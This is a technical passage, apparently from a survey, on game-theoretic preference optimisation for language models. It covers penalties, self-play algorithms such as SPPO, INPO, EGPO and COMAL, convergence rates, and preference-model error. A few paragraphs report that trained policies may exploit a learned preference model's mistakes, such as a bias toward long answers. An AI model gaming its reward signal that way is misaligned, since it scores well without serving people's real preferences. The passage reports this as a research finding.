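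A policy can be exploitable even when its regularised gap is exactly zero. Suppose a response G always beats every other response, the others all tie with one another, and the reference model gives G once in a million answers. G's win rate is always 0.5 higher than any other response's, so with β = 0.1 the equilibrium multiplies G's odds under the reference model by e⁵ ≈ 148. The equilibrium therefore gives G only about once in 6,700 answers, and a rival that always gives G beats it in more than 99.9% of plain comparisons.

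### Is the 50% guarantee worth giving up?

The argument against the penalty is that, in examples like G, the penalised equilibrium loses the 50% guarantee that Zhou and colleagues state for the original game. Their comparison of training algorithms therefore lists convergence to the original equilibrium separately. It includes no such result for Nash-MD, and for some methods that use no penalty, it lists convergence only for the average of all the policies from the run.

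Defenders of the penalty doubt the preferences, since a trained preference model may wrongly score G as unbeatable. The Nash policy of the original game would then always answer G. With the penalty, whatever the preference model's errors, no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. Kang derives a similar limit for reward-based training and concludes that the penalty reweights responses the base model already supports.

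The limit protects a developer when the preference model is wrong to favor G, but it also keeps the policy from adopting G when the preference model is right. The choice of β should therefore depend on how much one trusts the preference model about responses that the reference model rarely gives. When that trust is low, little is lost by giving up the guarantee, which was only that no rival would win more than half the time *according to the preference model*.

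In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, by self-play with no penalty, using a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters as the judge. Quality peaked at the third of nine rounds on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The model from the best round won 29.2% of comparisons after a correction for answer length, while three rounds with a penalty reached 35.4%. The researchers suspect that the unpenalised policy learned to exploit the preference model's mistakes. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by checking the preference model on the later policies' responses. Part of the difference may also come from tuning, because they tuned the type and strength of the penalty but ran the unpenalised method with its default settings.

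A more theoretical defence of the penalty is that it makes the game easier to learn, because the final policy can converge quickly to the penalised game's single equilibrium. The penalty also allows bounds that depend on the square of the learned preference model's error. A developer can still recover the original game's equilibrium by solving the penalised game repeatedly, each time using the last solution as the new reference model.

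Kang instead questions whether recovering the penalised policy is the right thing to measure. That policy deliberately keeps some probability on worse responses, and a learner has to get all those probabilities right before its penalised regret vanishes. A developer who uses the learned reward only to pick the best response needs much less accuracy. If the top response leads by at least a fixed margin under every reward function considered, the number of comparisons needed for an expected error of ε grows like log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε in earlier guarantees for the penalised policy. This argument relies on a Bradley–Terry reward with a clear winner. When A, B and C form a cycle, there is no top response to identify, and the weights in the mixture are what keep a rival from winning.

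### Other penalties

The KL penalty used so far, called reverse KL, averages over the trained policy's responses. Forward KL, or KL(π_ref, π), averages over the reference model's responses instead. The chi-squared penalty is the average, over the reference model's responses, of the squared difference between π(y) / π_ref(y) and 1. Each produces a different equilibrium. In the example with G, a reference probability of one in a million and β = 0.1 give:

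| Penalty | How often the equilibrium gives G | Win rate of always G against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | always | 50% |
| Forward KL | 80% | 60% |
| Reverse KL | 0.015% | above 99.9% |
| Chi-squared | 0.00035% | above 99.9% |

Forward KL hardly restrains the policy because it punishes dropping the reference model's responses, not adding new ones. The policy can keep the old responses at a fifth of their former probability and spend the rest on G. Its exploitability is therefore much lower if G is as good as the preference model indicates, and it would do the most harm of the three if G is a mistake. Chi-squared is the strictest here, since it lets probabilities rise only in proportion to the win rate, where reverse KL lets them rise exponentially. (The same β doesn't mean the same strength across penalties, so a developer would tune each one separately.)

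Tang and colleagues prove that a unique equilibrium exists for a broad family of convex penalties. Their proof that the final policy converges to it requires the penalty to curve at least as strongly as reverse KL. Of the penalties they tried, only forward KL on its own fails this condition, and combining it with some reverse KL satisfies it. In practice, their method adds the chosen penalty to the loss of an existing self-play algorithm.

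Their experiments on Mistral-7B gave these results after three rounds. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between a model's answers to the same prompt, so lower values mean more varied answers.

| Penalty | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 0.714 |

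Strengthening the forward KL penalty on its own shortened the answers and lowered the win rate. Tang and colleagues attribute the lower win rate to the missing convergence condition, but the weak restraint in the G example could also contribute. Combining forward and reverse KL worked best on Mistral-7B, whose answers had grown longer during training. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reverse KL alone did better, raising the win rate from 38.8% to 43.7%. On a small Gemma model, the best penalty raised the win rate by only 1.3 points.

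Reverse KL also increased variety the most, although researchers usually expect it to narrow a model's answers. Tang and colleagues suggest that a reference model trained on diverse text already has several good ways to answer, and that staying close to it preserves them.

These results favour using some penalty, and reverse KL is a sensible default. But they don't show which penalty gives the smallest duality gap in either game, because AlpacaEval uses a single fixed opponent.

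## How fast does self-play close the gap when preferences are known?

With three responses, a few lines of algebra give the Nash policy. A language model has too many responses for that, so developers use self-play: they compare the model's responses with one another, shift probability towards those that win, and repeat. To see how quickly this can work, suppose we can look up any P(y ≻ y') exactly and without effort, so that we need to count only the updates.

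### Multiplying by the win rate

The basic rule is the multiplicative-weights update, or Hedge, which Freund and Schapire applied to games in the 1990s. Round t starts from a policy π_t. The learner works out each response's win rate against π_t, then sets

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) × exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t

where η is the step size and Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the penalised best response from the regularised game, with π_t as the reference model and 1/η as the penalty weight. A small η therefore gives a cautious reply to the last policy, and a very large η gives the outright best response.

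Two groups independently built methods on this update in 2024, and both named their method Self-Play Preference Optimization. Swamy and colleagues shorten the name to SPO, while Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) use SPPO in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*.

Game solvers traditionally train two learners against each other, which for language models means keeping two large networks in memory. Swamy and colleagues proved that one learner playing against itself is enough. If both learners start from the same policy, they get the same payoffs because the game is symmetric, so they make the same updates and stay identical.

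SPPO adapts the update to a language model, whose possible responses are too many to list. For each prompt, the model generates five responses, and a preference model compares them with one another. A response's average result is its estimated win rate, P̂. Training adjusts the network so that log(π(y) / π_t(y)) is close to η(P̂ − 1/2), which raises the probability of responses that win more than half the time and lowers that of the rest. SPPO uses 1/2 in place of the exact normalising constant, which would take extra samples to estimate.

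### Why the average policy approaches equilibrium

A policy's fixed-comparator regret bounds the gap of the average iterate, as shown earlier, so it remains to prove that the regret grows only like √T. Write m_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 for the margin by which y beats the current policy. Using m_t in the update instead of the win rate changes nothing except Z_t. Taking logarithms and adding up T rounds gives, for any response y,

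log π_{T+1}(y) − log π_1(y) = η Σₜ m_t(y) − Σₜ log Z_t

The left side is at most log(1/π_1(y)), because no probability exceeds one. For the last term, note that π_t ties with itself, so its average margin is zero, and all margins lie in a range of width 1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, then gives log Z_t ≤ η²/8. Rearranging,

Σₜ m_t(y) ≤ log(1/π_1(y)) / η + ηT/8

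The left side is the regret against a rival that always answers y. If π_1 is uniform over n responses, the best step size is η = √(8 log n / T), which makes the regret at most √(T log n / 2). Dividing by T bounds the exploitability of the average policy π̄, and doubling gives

gap(π̄) ≤ √(2 log n / T)

With three responses, a gap of 0.1 takes about 220 rounds at a step size of 0.2.

Wu and colleagues state the same 1/√T rate for SPPO if each round's fit is exact. Swamy and colleagues show that any algorithm with sublinear regret can replace Hedge. They also prove a faster rate, of order 1/T, when one response beats all the others by more than some margin and the others are within that margin of one another. A developer who uses a method that handles cyclic preferences therefore loses little if one response turns out to be a clear winner.

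For text, the starting probability of the rival's response matters more than n. For the 400-token answer considered earlier, log(1/π_1(y)) is 277, so it takes about 55,000 rounds to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 against a rival that always gives that answer.

### Circling the equilibrium

The proof covers only the average policy, and the A/B/C example shows why. The run in the table starts from the uniform policy and uses η = 5, far above the theorem's step size, so that the policy completes a full circle in 19 updates. The last column is for the average of all policies up to that point.

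| Updates | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate against this policy | Against the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.264 | 0.513 | 56.3% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.252 | 0.651 | 54.6% | 55.9% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.303 | 0.665 | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| 11 | 0.021 | 0.931 | 0.048 | 66.7% | 52.3% |
| 17 | 0.774 | 0.152 | 0.075 | 79.4% | 51.8% |
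| 19 | 0.279 | 0.025 | 0.696 | 60.9% | 52.6% |

In the first update, C has a margin of 0.1 over the uniform policy, so its weight grows by a factor of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, while A and B shrink. Once C is common, B does well because it beats C. Then A rises because it beats B, and C returns because it beats A. After 17 updates, the average of all 18 policies is (0.167, 0.585, 0.248), close to the Nash policy (0.143, 0.571, 0.286), while the current policy loses to C nearly 80% of the time. (The average gets slightly worse in the last two updates, because a step this large leaves an error that more rounds don't remove.)

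A smaller step wouldn't make the final policy converge. Since every policy ties with the Nash policy π* in this example, the margins m_t average to zero under π*, and the update gives

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) = KL(π*, π_t) + log Z_t

The margins also average to zero under π_t, so log Z_t is positive unless every response ties with π_t. Every update therefore moves the policy further from equilibrium, and smaller steps slow this but don't stop it. In the table, the divergence grows from 0.14 to 0.90 in 17 updates.

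### Deploying an average

The guarantee requires keeping every model from the run, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their outputs. Each answer comes from one model drawn at random, so all of them have to be available. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the 220 models from the three-response calculation would need about 3 terabytes. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) call this highly inefficient and say they know of nobody who has done it.

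Drawing a model at random also makes the product inconsistent across users. In the example, one user might get a model that nearly always answers B, and another a model that usually answers A.

Training a single new model to imitate the mixture removes the need to store the mixture itself. If no set of responses changes in probability by more than δ, the duality gap grows by at most 2δ.

Swamy and colleagues' practical version instead returns whichever policy did best on validation data. In the example, the best of the first 18 policies loses to some rival 53.6% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the average. That isn't much worse, but to find the best policy, the developer would need to know how exploitable each one is. Wu and colleagues report results for the last round's model, which their theorem doesn't cover.

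### Pulling the policy back towards the reference

The penalty for leaving the reference model can stop the circling. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies mirror descent, a family of methods that includes Hedge, to the regularised game. Its update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) × π_ref(y)^(ηβ) × exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

The first two factors form a geometric mixture, which pulls the policy slightly back towards the reference in each round. With β = 0.1 and the same start and step size as in the table, ten updates bring the policy to (0.14, 0.41, 0.45). The regularised equilibrium is (0.15, 0.42, 0.43).

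Nash-MD, the earlier algorithm of Munos and colleagues, uses almost the same update, but its opponent is the geometric mixture instead of π_t. The mixture is hard to sample from because normalising it requires summing over every possible text, so in practice Nash-MD approximates it one token at a time. INPO, by contrast, needs only responses from the current model.

INPO also avoids estimating win rates. Dividing the update for one response by the update for another removes the normalising constant:

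log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_{t+1}(y')) = (1 − ηβ) log(π_t(y) / π_t(y')) + ηβ log(π_ref(y) / π_ref(y')) + η [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)]

The term in square brackets would take many comparisons to estimate. INPO instead draws y and y' from the current policy π_t, compares them once, and uses +η/2 for the last term if y wins and −η/2 if it loses. It then fits the new policy by minimising the squared error. The ±η/2 values have the right average because y' is drawn at random from π_t. A response that beats π_t 60% of the time gets +η/2 in 60% of its pairs and −η/2 in the rest, for an average of 0.1η. The exact term, averaged over y', is also 0.1η.

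Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the regularised game, the average policy's gap shrinks like 1/√T and the last policy's KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium, KL(π*, π_T), shrinks like 1/T. The constants are large. With β = 0.1, the bound on the divergence is at least 3,200 / (T + 1), so guaranteeing a divergence of 0.1 takes at least about 32,000 rounds. Both results assume that every policy in the run keeps each response's log-probability within a fixed amount of its value under the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody has verified this assumption.

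Liu and colleagues give a better bound for the same update without it. If η is at most β / (β² + 0.5), each update multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − ηβ/2. The divergence therefore falls exponentially, which optimisation researchers call linear convergence. With β = 0.1 and the largest allowed η, the bound halves about every 70 updates. According to Zhou and colleagues, Nash-MD's divergence also falls exponentially at first with a fixed step size, but it may then level off at an error proportional to η/β. Choosing the step size to suit the number of updates, T, gives a convergence rate of about 1/T.

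### Answering the next opponent

Circling can also be seen as a problem of timing. The multiplicative-weights update responds to π_t, but by the time the learner uses the new policy, its opponent is π_{t+1}. Suppose the learner could use win rates against the next policy instead:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) × exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+1})) / Z_t

Then the algebra that showed the drift away from equilibrium gives KL(π*, π_{t+1}) = KL(π*, π_t) − KL(π_{t+1}, π_t). Every update now moves the policy closer to π*. But π_{t+1} appears on both sides of the update, so the learner has to guess it or solve for it.

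In its standard form, optimistic mirror descent replaces P(y ≻ π_t) with 2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1}), which assumes that win rates will change by as much as they did in the last round. ONPO, a 2025 method, applies this idea to language models. According to Zhou and colleagues, it achieves a duality gap of order 1/T in the original game, but only for the average policy. Swamy and colleagues note that optimistic mirror descent can also make the last policy converge.

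Extragradient methods take a trial step from π_t to a provisional policy, measure win rates against it, then go back to π_t and use those win rates for the real step. Each update therefore needs two rounds of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues apply this to the regularised game in EGPO. They prove that the divergence of the last policy falls by a factor of 1 − ηβ per update and that the regularised gap falls at the same rate. With β chosen to suit a target gap ε, as described earlier, they also prove that the last policy reaches that gap in the original game, after what they report as roughly 1/ε updates.

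That figure leaves out the number of responses, n. The theorem requires a step size of at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), so the number of updates grows like n/ε. With β = 0.1 and three responses, about 160 updates guarantee a tenfold fall in the divergence. With 1,000 responses, the same guarantee takes about 46,000. Liu and colleagues' bound for plain mirror descent doesn't depend on n, so even at β = 0.01 it is better above about 50 responses. In simulations, however, EGPO beat the alternatives by the most at β = 0.01, which suggests that the dependence on n comes from the proof rather than the algorithm.

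Mirror Prox, which Nemirovski published in 2004, also takes a trial step before each real one. In 2025, Tiapkin and colleagues built on it to create Nash Mirror Prox, a method for preference games. They proved that its last policy converges linearly in the regularised game, at a rate that doesn't depend on n.

COMAL, Liu and colleagues' own method, solves for the next policy instead of guessing it. It uses the procedure mentioned earlier, in which each regularised equilibrium becomes the next reference model. The equilibrium formula for each regularised game is exactly the update above with η = 1/β, so each solution is closer to the original Nash policy. In the A/B/C example with β = 0.1, the first three solutions are:

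- (0.15, 0.42, 0.43), at a divergence of 0.054 from the Nash policy
- (0.09, 0.52, 0.38), at 0.027
- (0.09, 0.60, 0.31), at 0.014

The gap itself doesn't fall every time. The best rival wins 51.7%, then 52.0%, then 51.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game for any fixed β. They give no convergence rate, and each step requires solving a whole game exactly. Their theorem also assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response the starting model could give. This assumption holds in the A/B/C example, but it fails whenever one response beats all the others, because the Nash policy then gives only that response. For a language model, the assumption would require an equilibrium that gives even gibberish positive probability. The method may well converge without this assumption, but the proof doesn't cover that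 case.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. "Divergence" means KL(π*, π), where π* is the regularised equilibrium. For MPO (magnetic preference optimization, another 2024 method), the table lists the guarantees that Zhou and colleagues attribute to it.

| Method | Game | Policy covered | Guarantee after T updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | original | average | gap of order 1/√T |
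| ONPO | original | average | gap of order 1/T |
| Nash-MD | regularised | last | divergence of order 1/T |
| INPO | regularised | average | gap of order 1/√T |
| INPO | regularised | last | divergence of order 1/T, or linear with a small fixed step |
| MPO | regularised | last | linear |
| MPO | original | last | converges, no rate |
| EGPO | regularised | last | divergence and gap, linear |
| EGPO, with β set for a target gap | original | last | gap of order n/T |
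| Nash Mirror Prox | regularised | last | linear |
| COMAL | original | last | converges, no rate |

### Testing the methods

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on three responses with cyclic preferences. Response b beats a with probability 0.9, c beats b with 0.9, and a beats c with 0.8, so the Nash policy is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). All runs started from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), with enough sampled comparisons to make noise unimportant. Iterative DPO, which refits a Bradley–Terry-based objective in every round, jumped between policies that almost always gave one response. SPPO and iterative IPO cycled without converging. INPO converged, but to the regularised equilibrium. Only COMAL reached the Nash policy. These results match the theory and confirm that the last iterate fails to converge for the methods whose proofs cover only the average.

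The same researchers then trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small open language model, for up to 42 iterations, each taking about five hours on eight GPUs. The COMAL run was identical to an INPO run for the first 12 iterations and then updated the reference model. It kept improving until the sixth pass through the prompts, while the INPO runs began to decline after the fifth. The table gives the win rate of COMAL's best checkpoint against each alternative's best checkpoint.

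| Opponent | COMAL's win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.5% |
| DPO, one round | 70.6% |
| IPO, one round | 68.8% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% |
| INPO, smaller steps | 55.2% |
| INPO, larger steps | 51.3% |

COMAL won every match-up, but the last is the most relevant because that INPO run differs from COMAL mainly in keeping its original reference model. The percentages are consistent with 805 test prompts. If so, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, and COMAL's 51.3% win rate is less than one standard error from a tie. The evidence for moving the reference is therefore much weaker on a language model than on three responses. Wins over six particular opponents also do not bound the duality gap.

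Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on Gemma-2-2B, another small model. EGPO's best checkpoints beat the reference model about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD, and beat Nash-MD's checkpoints head to head 53% to 56% of the time. When they ran Nash-MD with an existing policy-gradient implementation, it beat the reference only 55% of the time. The two Nash-MD implementations therefore differed by about 18 points, while EGPO and the better Nash-MD implementation differed by about 4.

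Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. They started from a Llama-3-8B model that won 16.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after length correction. Three rounds of INPO raised this to 42.6%, while three rounds of SPPO raised it to 32.8%. Without its regularisation penalty, INPO in theory makes the same update as SPPO, but it still reached 41.6%, so most of the difference must come from the loss function, the choice of training pairs or the tuning. At this scale, how well a method approximates its update seems to matter more than its rate of convergence.

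### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the learner carries out each update exactly, but updates in real training runs are far from exact. Wu and colleagues' theorem requires a step size of order 1/√T, or around one for three rounds, whereas they used 1,000. Applied exactly to the A/B/C example, that step would multiply C's weight by e^100 in the first round and turn the method into repeated best responses. The model doesn't collapse like this, presumably because each round makes only one pass over its prompts at a low learning rate and stops far short of the target. Liu and colleagues began with a step size of 500, several hundred thousand times the largest that their convergence bound allows for the penalty they used.

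The choice of pairs departs from the theory too. INPO's single-comparison method depends on drawing both responses at random from the current policy. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses, ran a tournament, and trained on the best and the worst. This takes only eleven comparisons and gives a clear signal, but the losing response is no longer a random draw, so minimizing the loss no longer gives INPO's exact update. Even with random pairs, training compares only responses the model already gives, so it can miss strong rivals.

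Noise in the win rates is another source of error. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis of EGPO, this noise adds an error term that doesn't shrink with more updates. With three responses and β = 0.1, keeping this term below 0.1 requires about 220 comparisons per response each time the method measures win rates. INPO uses one comparison per pair, but its convergence theorems assume exact win rates.

The proofs also treat the policy as a table, with a separate adjustable number for every prompt and response, so raising the probability of one response has no effect on other prompts. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes one response more likely can change thousands of others, and there may be no setting of the weights that gives the exact solution. Zhou and colleagues replace each inner fitting problem with a single gradient step, which removes one source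 of error, but they still derive the method for tables. Their derivation also requires pairs drawn uniformly from all responses. For text, they approximate this by sampling from the current model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common.

The remaining assumption is that the preference function is known and correct. Wu and colleagues trained against PairRM, a small preference model, and then used it to judge the results. It preferred the last iterative IPO model to the last SPPO model. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, SPPO had a length-corrected win rate of 28.5%, compared with 20.1% for iterative IPO. Wu and colleagues think that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers, and its responses were about a quarter longer than SPPO's. If they are right, iterative IPO did better in the game defined by PairRM but worse on the preferences that PairRM was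 supposed to represent.

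## How does error in a learned preference model become a duality gap?

In practice, self-play uses a preference model P̂ fitted to a fixed set of labelled comparisons. Training may find the exact Nash policy π̂ of the game defined by P̂. But people's real preferences P differ from P̂, and a rival policy can exploit the difference to beat π̂ under P. How much it can win by depends on where the errors in P̂ are as well as on their size.

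### When every estimate is close

Suppose that every estimated probability is within ε of the true one. A rival's win rate against π̂ is an average of such probabilities, so the estimated and true win rates also differ by at most ε. No rival wins more than half the time in the estimated game. So for every rival π,

P(π ≻ π̂) ≤ P̂(π ≻ π̂) + ε ≤ 1/2 + ε

The exploitability of π̂ is therefore at most ε, and its duality gap is at most 2ε. If training stops early with a gap of δ in the estimated game, the true gap is at most δ + 2ε. The same proof works with a KL penalty, because the penalties are identical in the two games and cancel.

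In the A/B/C example, suppose the learned model is off by 0.05 on every pair. It gives A a 65% chance against B instead of 70%, B a 65% chance against C instead of 60%, and C an 85% chance against A instead of 90%. The estimated Nash policy is then (0.23, 0.54, 0.23). Under the true preferences, C beats this policy 53.8% of the time, so the duality gap is 0.077, a little below the limit of 0.1.

The 2ε bound cannot be improved in general. With two responses, P̂ may barely favour one while people prefer the other by a margin of ε, which makes the gap 2ε. But if people prefer one response to every other by more than ε, that response also wins every comparison under P̂, and the gap is zero.

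Developers rarely know ε and usually report accuracy instead, which is how often the model picks the response that the labels favour. Ye and colleagues trained a reward model and a general preference model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same comparisons. The preference model was right on 94.8% of reasoning comparisons and the reward model on 87.8%, while the two differed by less than two points in each of the other three categories. This is a reason to prefer the general model, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee a small ε. If the true probability is 0.99 and a model outputs 0.51, it picks the right response but is off by 0.48.

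### When only the average error is small

Fitting the preference model P̂ to data controls its average error on pairs like those in the data, but its error on some pairs may be far larger. Suppose both responses in each pair come from the reference model π_ref, and let ε_avg be the root-mean-square error of P̂ on such pairs.

The proof above needs the error on different pairs, with one response from the rival π and the other from π̂. Reweighting converts one average into the other:

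P(π ≻ π̂) − P̂(π ≻ π̂) = average over reference pairs of [π(y)/π_ref(y)] × [π̂(y')/π_ref(y')] × [P(y ≻ y') − P̂(y ≻ y')]

The two ratios are large when the policies give responses that the reference model seldom gives. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the whole average is at most

ε_avg × √(C(π) C(π̂)), where C(π) = Σ_y π(y)² / π_ref(y)

C(π) is the *coverage coefficient* of π. It equals 1 when π matches the reference model and grows as π shifts toward responses that are rare under that model. C(π) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence used in the earlier comparison of penalties. Each comparison involves two responses, so the bound depends on the coverage of both the rival and the learned policy.

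Suppose the reference model answers A 49.5% of the time, B 49.5% and C 1%. The preference model is exact, except that it gives C a 40% chance of beating A instead of 90%. Fewer than 1% of sampled pairs put A against C, so the root-mean-square error is only 0.05. But the estimated Nash policy always answers A, because A seems to beat both alternatives, and its true duality gap is 0.8. If every error were at most 0.05, the gap could not exceed 0.1.

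### Why covering the Nash policy is not enough

When preferences come from a reward, the data need to cover roughly only the policy that the learner is looking for. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) assume a Bradley–Terry reward and change one line of DPO, so that training penalises chi-squared divergence as well as KL divergence. With n comparisons and a suitably chosen penalty weight, the resulting policy's reward falls short of any chosen competitor's by at most order √(C/n), where C is the competitor's own coverage coefficient. The constant in this bound grows exponentially with the largest reward. So if the data cover the best policy, the learner does nearly as well as that policy, however badly the data cover everything else.

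The paper's example shows what the stronger chi-squared penalty prevents. The reference model gives a response of middling reward half the time and two others, one excellent and one terrible, with probability 1/(2n) each. There is a fair chance that n comparisons include neither rare response, and the fitted reward may then favour the terrible one. With a weak KL penalty, DPO moves much of its probability to that response and loses a fixed amount of reward, however large n is. The chi-squared penalty limits how much probability a rare response can gain, so the new method's reward stays within about 1/√n of the middling response's.

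General preferences don't allow this kind of guarantee, as Huang and colleagues also prove. A small game makes the reason visible. Take three responses, D, E and F. People split evenly between D and E, and the data contain as many comparisons of those two as anyone could want, but none with F. Two sets of preferences fit the data equally well:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| D's win rate against F | 0.75 | 0 |
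| E's win rate against F | 0 | 0.75 |
| A Nash policy | always D | always E |

In both cases the data cover the Nash policy thoroughly, but the learner can't tell which case it is in. If it always gives D or always gives E, F might beat that response every time. The safest policy is to give D, E and F a third of the time each. Some rival then wins 58.3% of comparisons in either case, so the gap is 1/6. Every other policy has a larger gap in at least one of the two cases, and collecting more comparisons of D with E would not change this.

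This couldn't happen under Bradley–Terry. D and E would have the same reward, so F would beat both or lose to both. If always answering D were optimal, F would have to lose to both, and the learner could safely answer D or E without ever having seen F. Bradley–Terry gives each response its own reward, so comparisons with D are also evidence about how E would do. A general preference model doesn't link comparisons in this way, so a response that doesn't beat D can still beat E decisively.

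The result predates its use for language models. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) studies games in which two players choose actions, possibly over several steps, and a learner sees only a fixed record of past play. Cui and Du construct two games with two actions per player and identical payoffs in three of the four combinations. The fourth payoff is 0 in one game and 1 in the other, so the equilibrium is a different pair of actions in each game. If the record lacks the fourth combination, no algorithm can guarantee a duality gap below 0.25 in both games.

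Cui and Du then give a condition that does suffice, called unilateral concentration, which requires the data to cover every pair of strategies in which at least one player follows the equilibrium. In a preference game, the data must compare each response the Nash policy gives with every possible response, but they need not compare two responses that it never gives. If one of 1,000 responses beats all the others, only the 999 pairs that include it are needed, out of 499,500, although the learner doesn't know in advance which pairs those are.

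### Planning for the worst case

Even with the right coverage, solving the estimated game directly can produce an equilibrium with responses that look good only because there is little data on them. Ye and colleagues expect this from the plug-in approach, since optimising hard against P̂ pushes the policy towards responses where P̂ is unreliable.

Their alternative is a pessimistic algorithm, which judges each policy by the worst preferences that are still consistent with the data. It starts from a finite set of candidate preference functions, which they assume includes the true one, and works as follows:

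1. Find the candidate P̂ that makes the observed labels most likely.
2. Keep every candidate whose predictions are close to those of P̂ on the data. The squared differences, summed over the n comparisons, may not exceed L = log(number of candidates / δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.
3. For each policy, find its lowest penalised payoff over all rivals and all the remaining candidates. Output the policy for which this lowest payoff is highest.

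With high probability the true preference function survives step 2. The pessimistic payoff of the output π̂ is then no higher than its true payoff against its worst rival. And because π̂ maximises the pessimistic payoff, it does at least as well on this measure as the true equilibrium π* does. Putting these together,

exploitability(π̂) ≤ 1/2 − pessimistic payoff of π̂ ≤ 1/2 − pessimistic payoff of π*

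The last quantity is small if the surviving candidates agree about how π* does against each rival. It doesn't depend on their disagreement about π̂ or about any pair that doesn't involve π*. With pessimism, the data therefore has to cover only the pairs that include the equilibrium, rather than all pairs. But pessimism can't replace missing comparisons. If the two cases in the D/E/F game are the only candidates, both survive, and without a penalty the algorithm gives each response a third of the time.

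The theorem of Ye and colleagues bounds the exploitability in the penalised game by 4√(2LC/n), and so bounds the duality gap by twice that. Here C is a different kind of coverage coefficient. It compares how much a candidate can differ from P̂ on pairs of π* with a rival to how much it differs on the data, in the worst case over rivals and candidates. With a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires about 215,000 comparisons even if C is 1, and proportionally more if C is larger. A neural network can represent far more than a million candidates.

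Cui and Du apply the same principle to a table of payoffs. For one player, they lower each estimated payoff by an allowance that shrinks as the number of observations grows, then solve the resulting game. For the other player, they raise the payoffs instead. If the data cover all pairs of K responses equally, their bound for a one-step game is of order K/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Cui and Du call their coverage condition minimal, but Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a self-play version of their method under a condition they describe as much weaker. The two results are compatible because the impossibility theorem allows any one comparison to be missing, including one that decides the game. A condition can be weaker if it accounts for how much a missing comparison matters. For example, if the Nash policy gives some response only 1% of the time, then by the chain above, knowing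 nothing about how that response does against rivals adds at most 0.01 to the exploitability of a pessimistic policy.

Probably no fixed dataset for a language model has good coverage. Ye and colleagues cite a published training run in which the trained policy's responses were, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as likely under that policy as under the starting model. They also considered using the larger of two sizes of the Gemma chat model to collect data for the smaller, and measured an average KL divergence of 456 between them. If the divergence from a policy to its data source is that large, the density-based coefficient C(π) is at least e⁴⁵⁶, or about 10¹⁹⁸.

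These figures overstate the problem if preference functions generalise well. The coefficient in the pessimistic theorem depends on whether two candidate functions that agree on the data can disagree elsewhere, and functions that agree on one wording of an answer will probably agree on a close paraphrase too. Nobody has measured this coefficient for a language model. Ye and colleagues conclude that it probably becomes extremely large in realistic cases, so they collect new comparisons during training. Their experiments with fixed data use ordinary DPO and IPO, so the pessimistic algorithm remains untested at this scale.

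### A penalty makes small errors matter less

The bounds so far are proportional to the error. Lee and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, the regularised gap can instead shrink with the square of the error. Here are the true gaps in the A/B/C example when P̂ is off by the same amount on every pair, in the same directions as before. The regularised game has β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model.

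| Error on each pair | Original gap | Limit 2ε | Regularised gap | Limit 4ε²/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.1 | 0.0071 | 0.1 |
| 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.05 | 0.0018 | 0.025 |

Halving the preference model's error roughly halves the original game's duality gap but divides the regularised game's gap by four. The proof is shortest when every estimated preference probability is within ε of its true value. Let π̂ be the equilibrium of the estimated regularised game, π̃ the best response to π̂ under the true preferences, and X the true exploitability of π̂ in the regularised game. For each response y, let e(y) = P(y ≻ π̂) − P̂(y ≻ π̂) be the error in its estimated win rate against π̂.

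In the estimated game, π̃ scores at most 1/2 against π̂. Whatever it gains in the true game must therefore come from these errors, so X is at most the average of e(y) over responses from π̃. But the average of e(y) over responses from π̂ itself is exactly zero, because every policy ties with itself under both P and P̂. Subtracting this zero gives

X ≤ Σ_y [π̃(y) − π̂(y)] e(y) ≤ εD, where D = Σ_y |π̃(y) − π̂(y)|

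So a rival can exploit the errors only to the extent that it differs from π̂.

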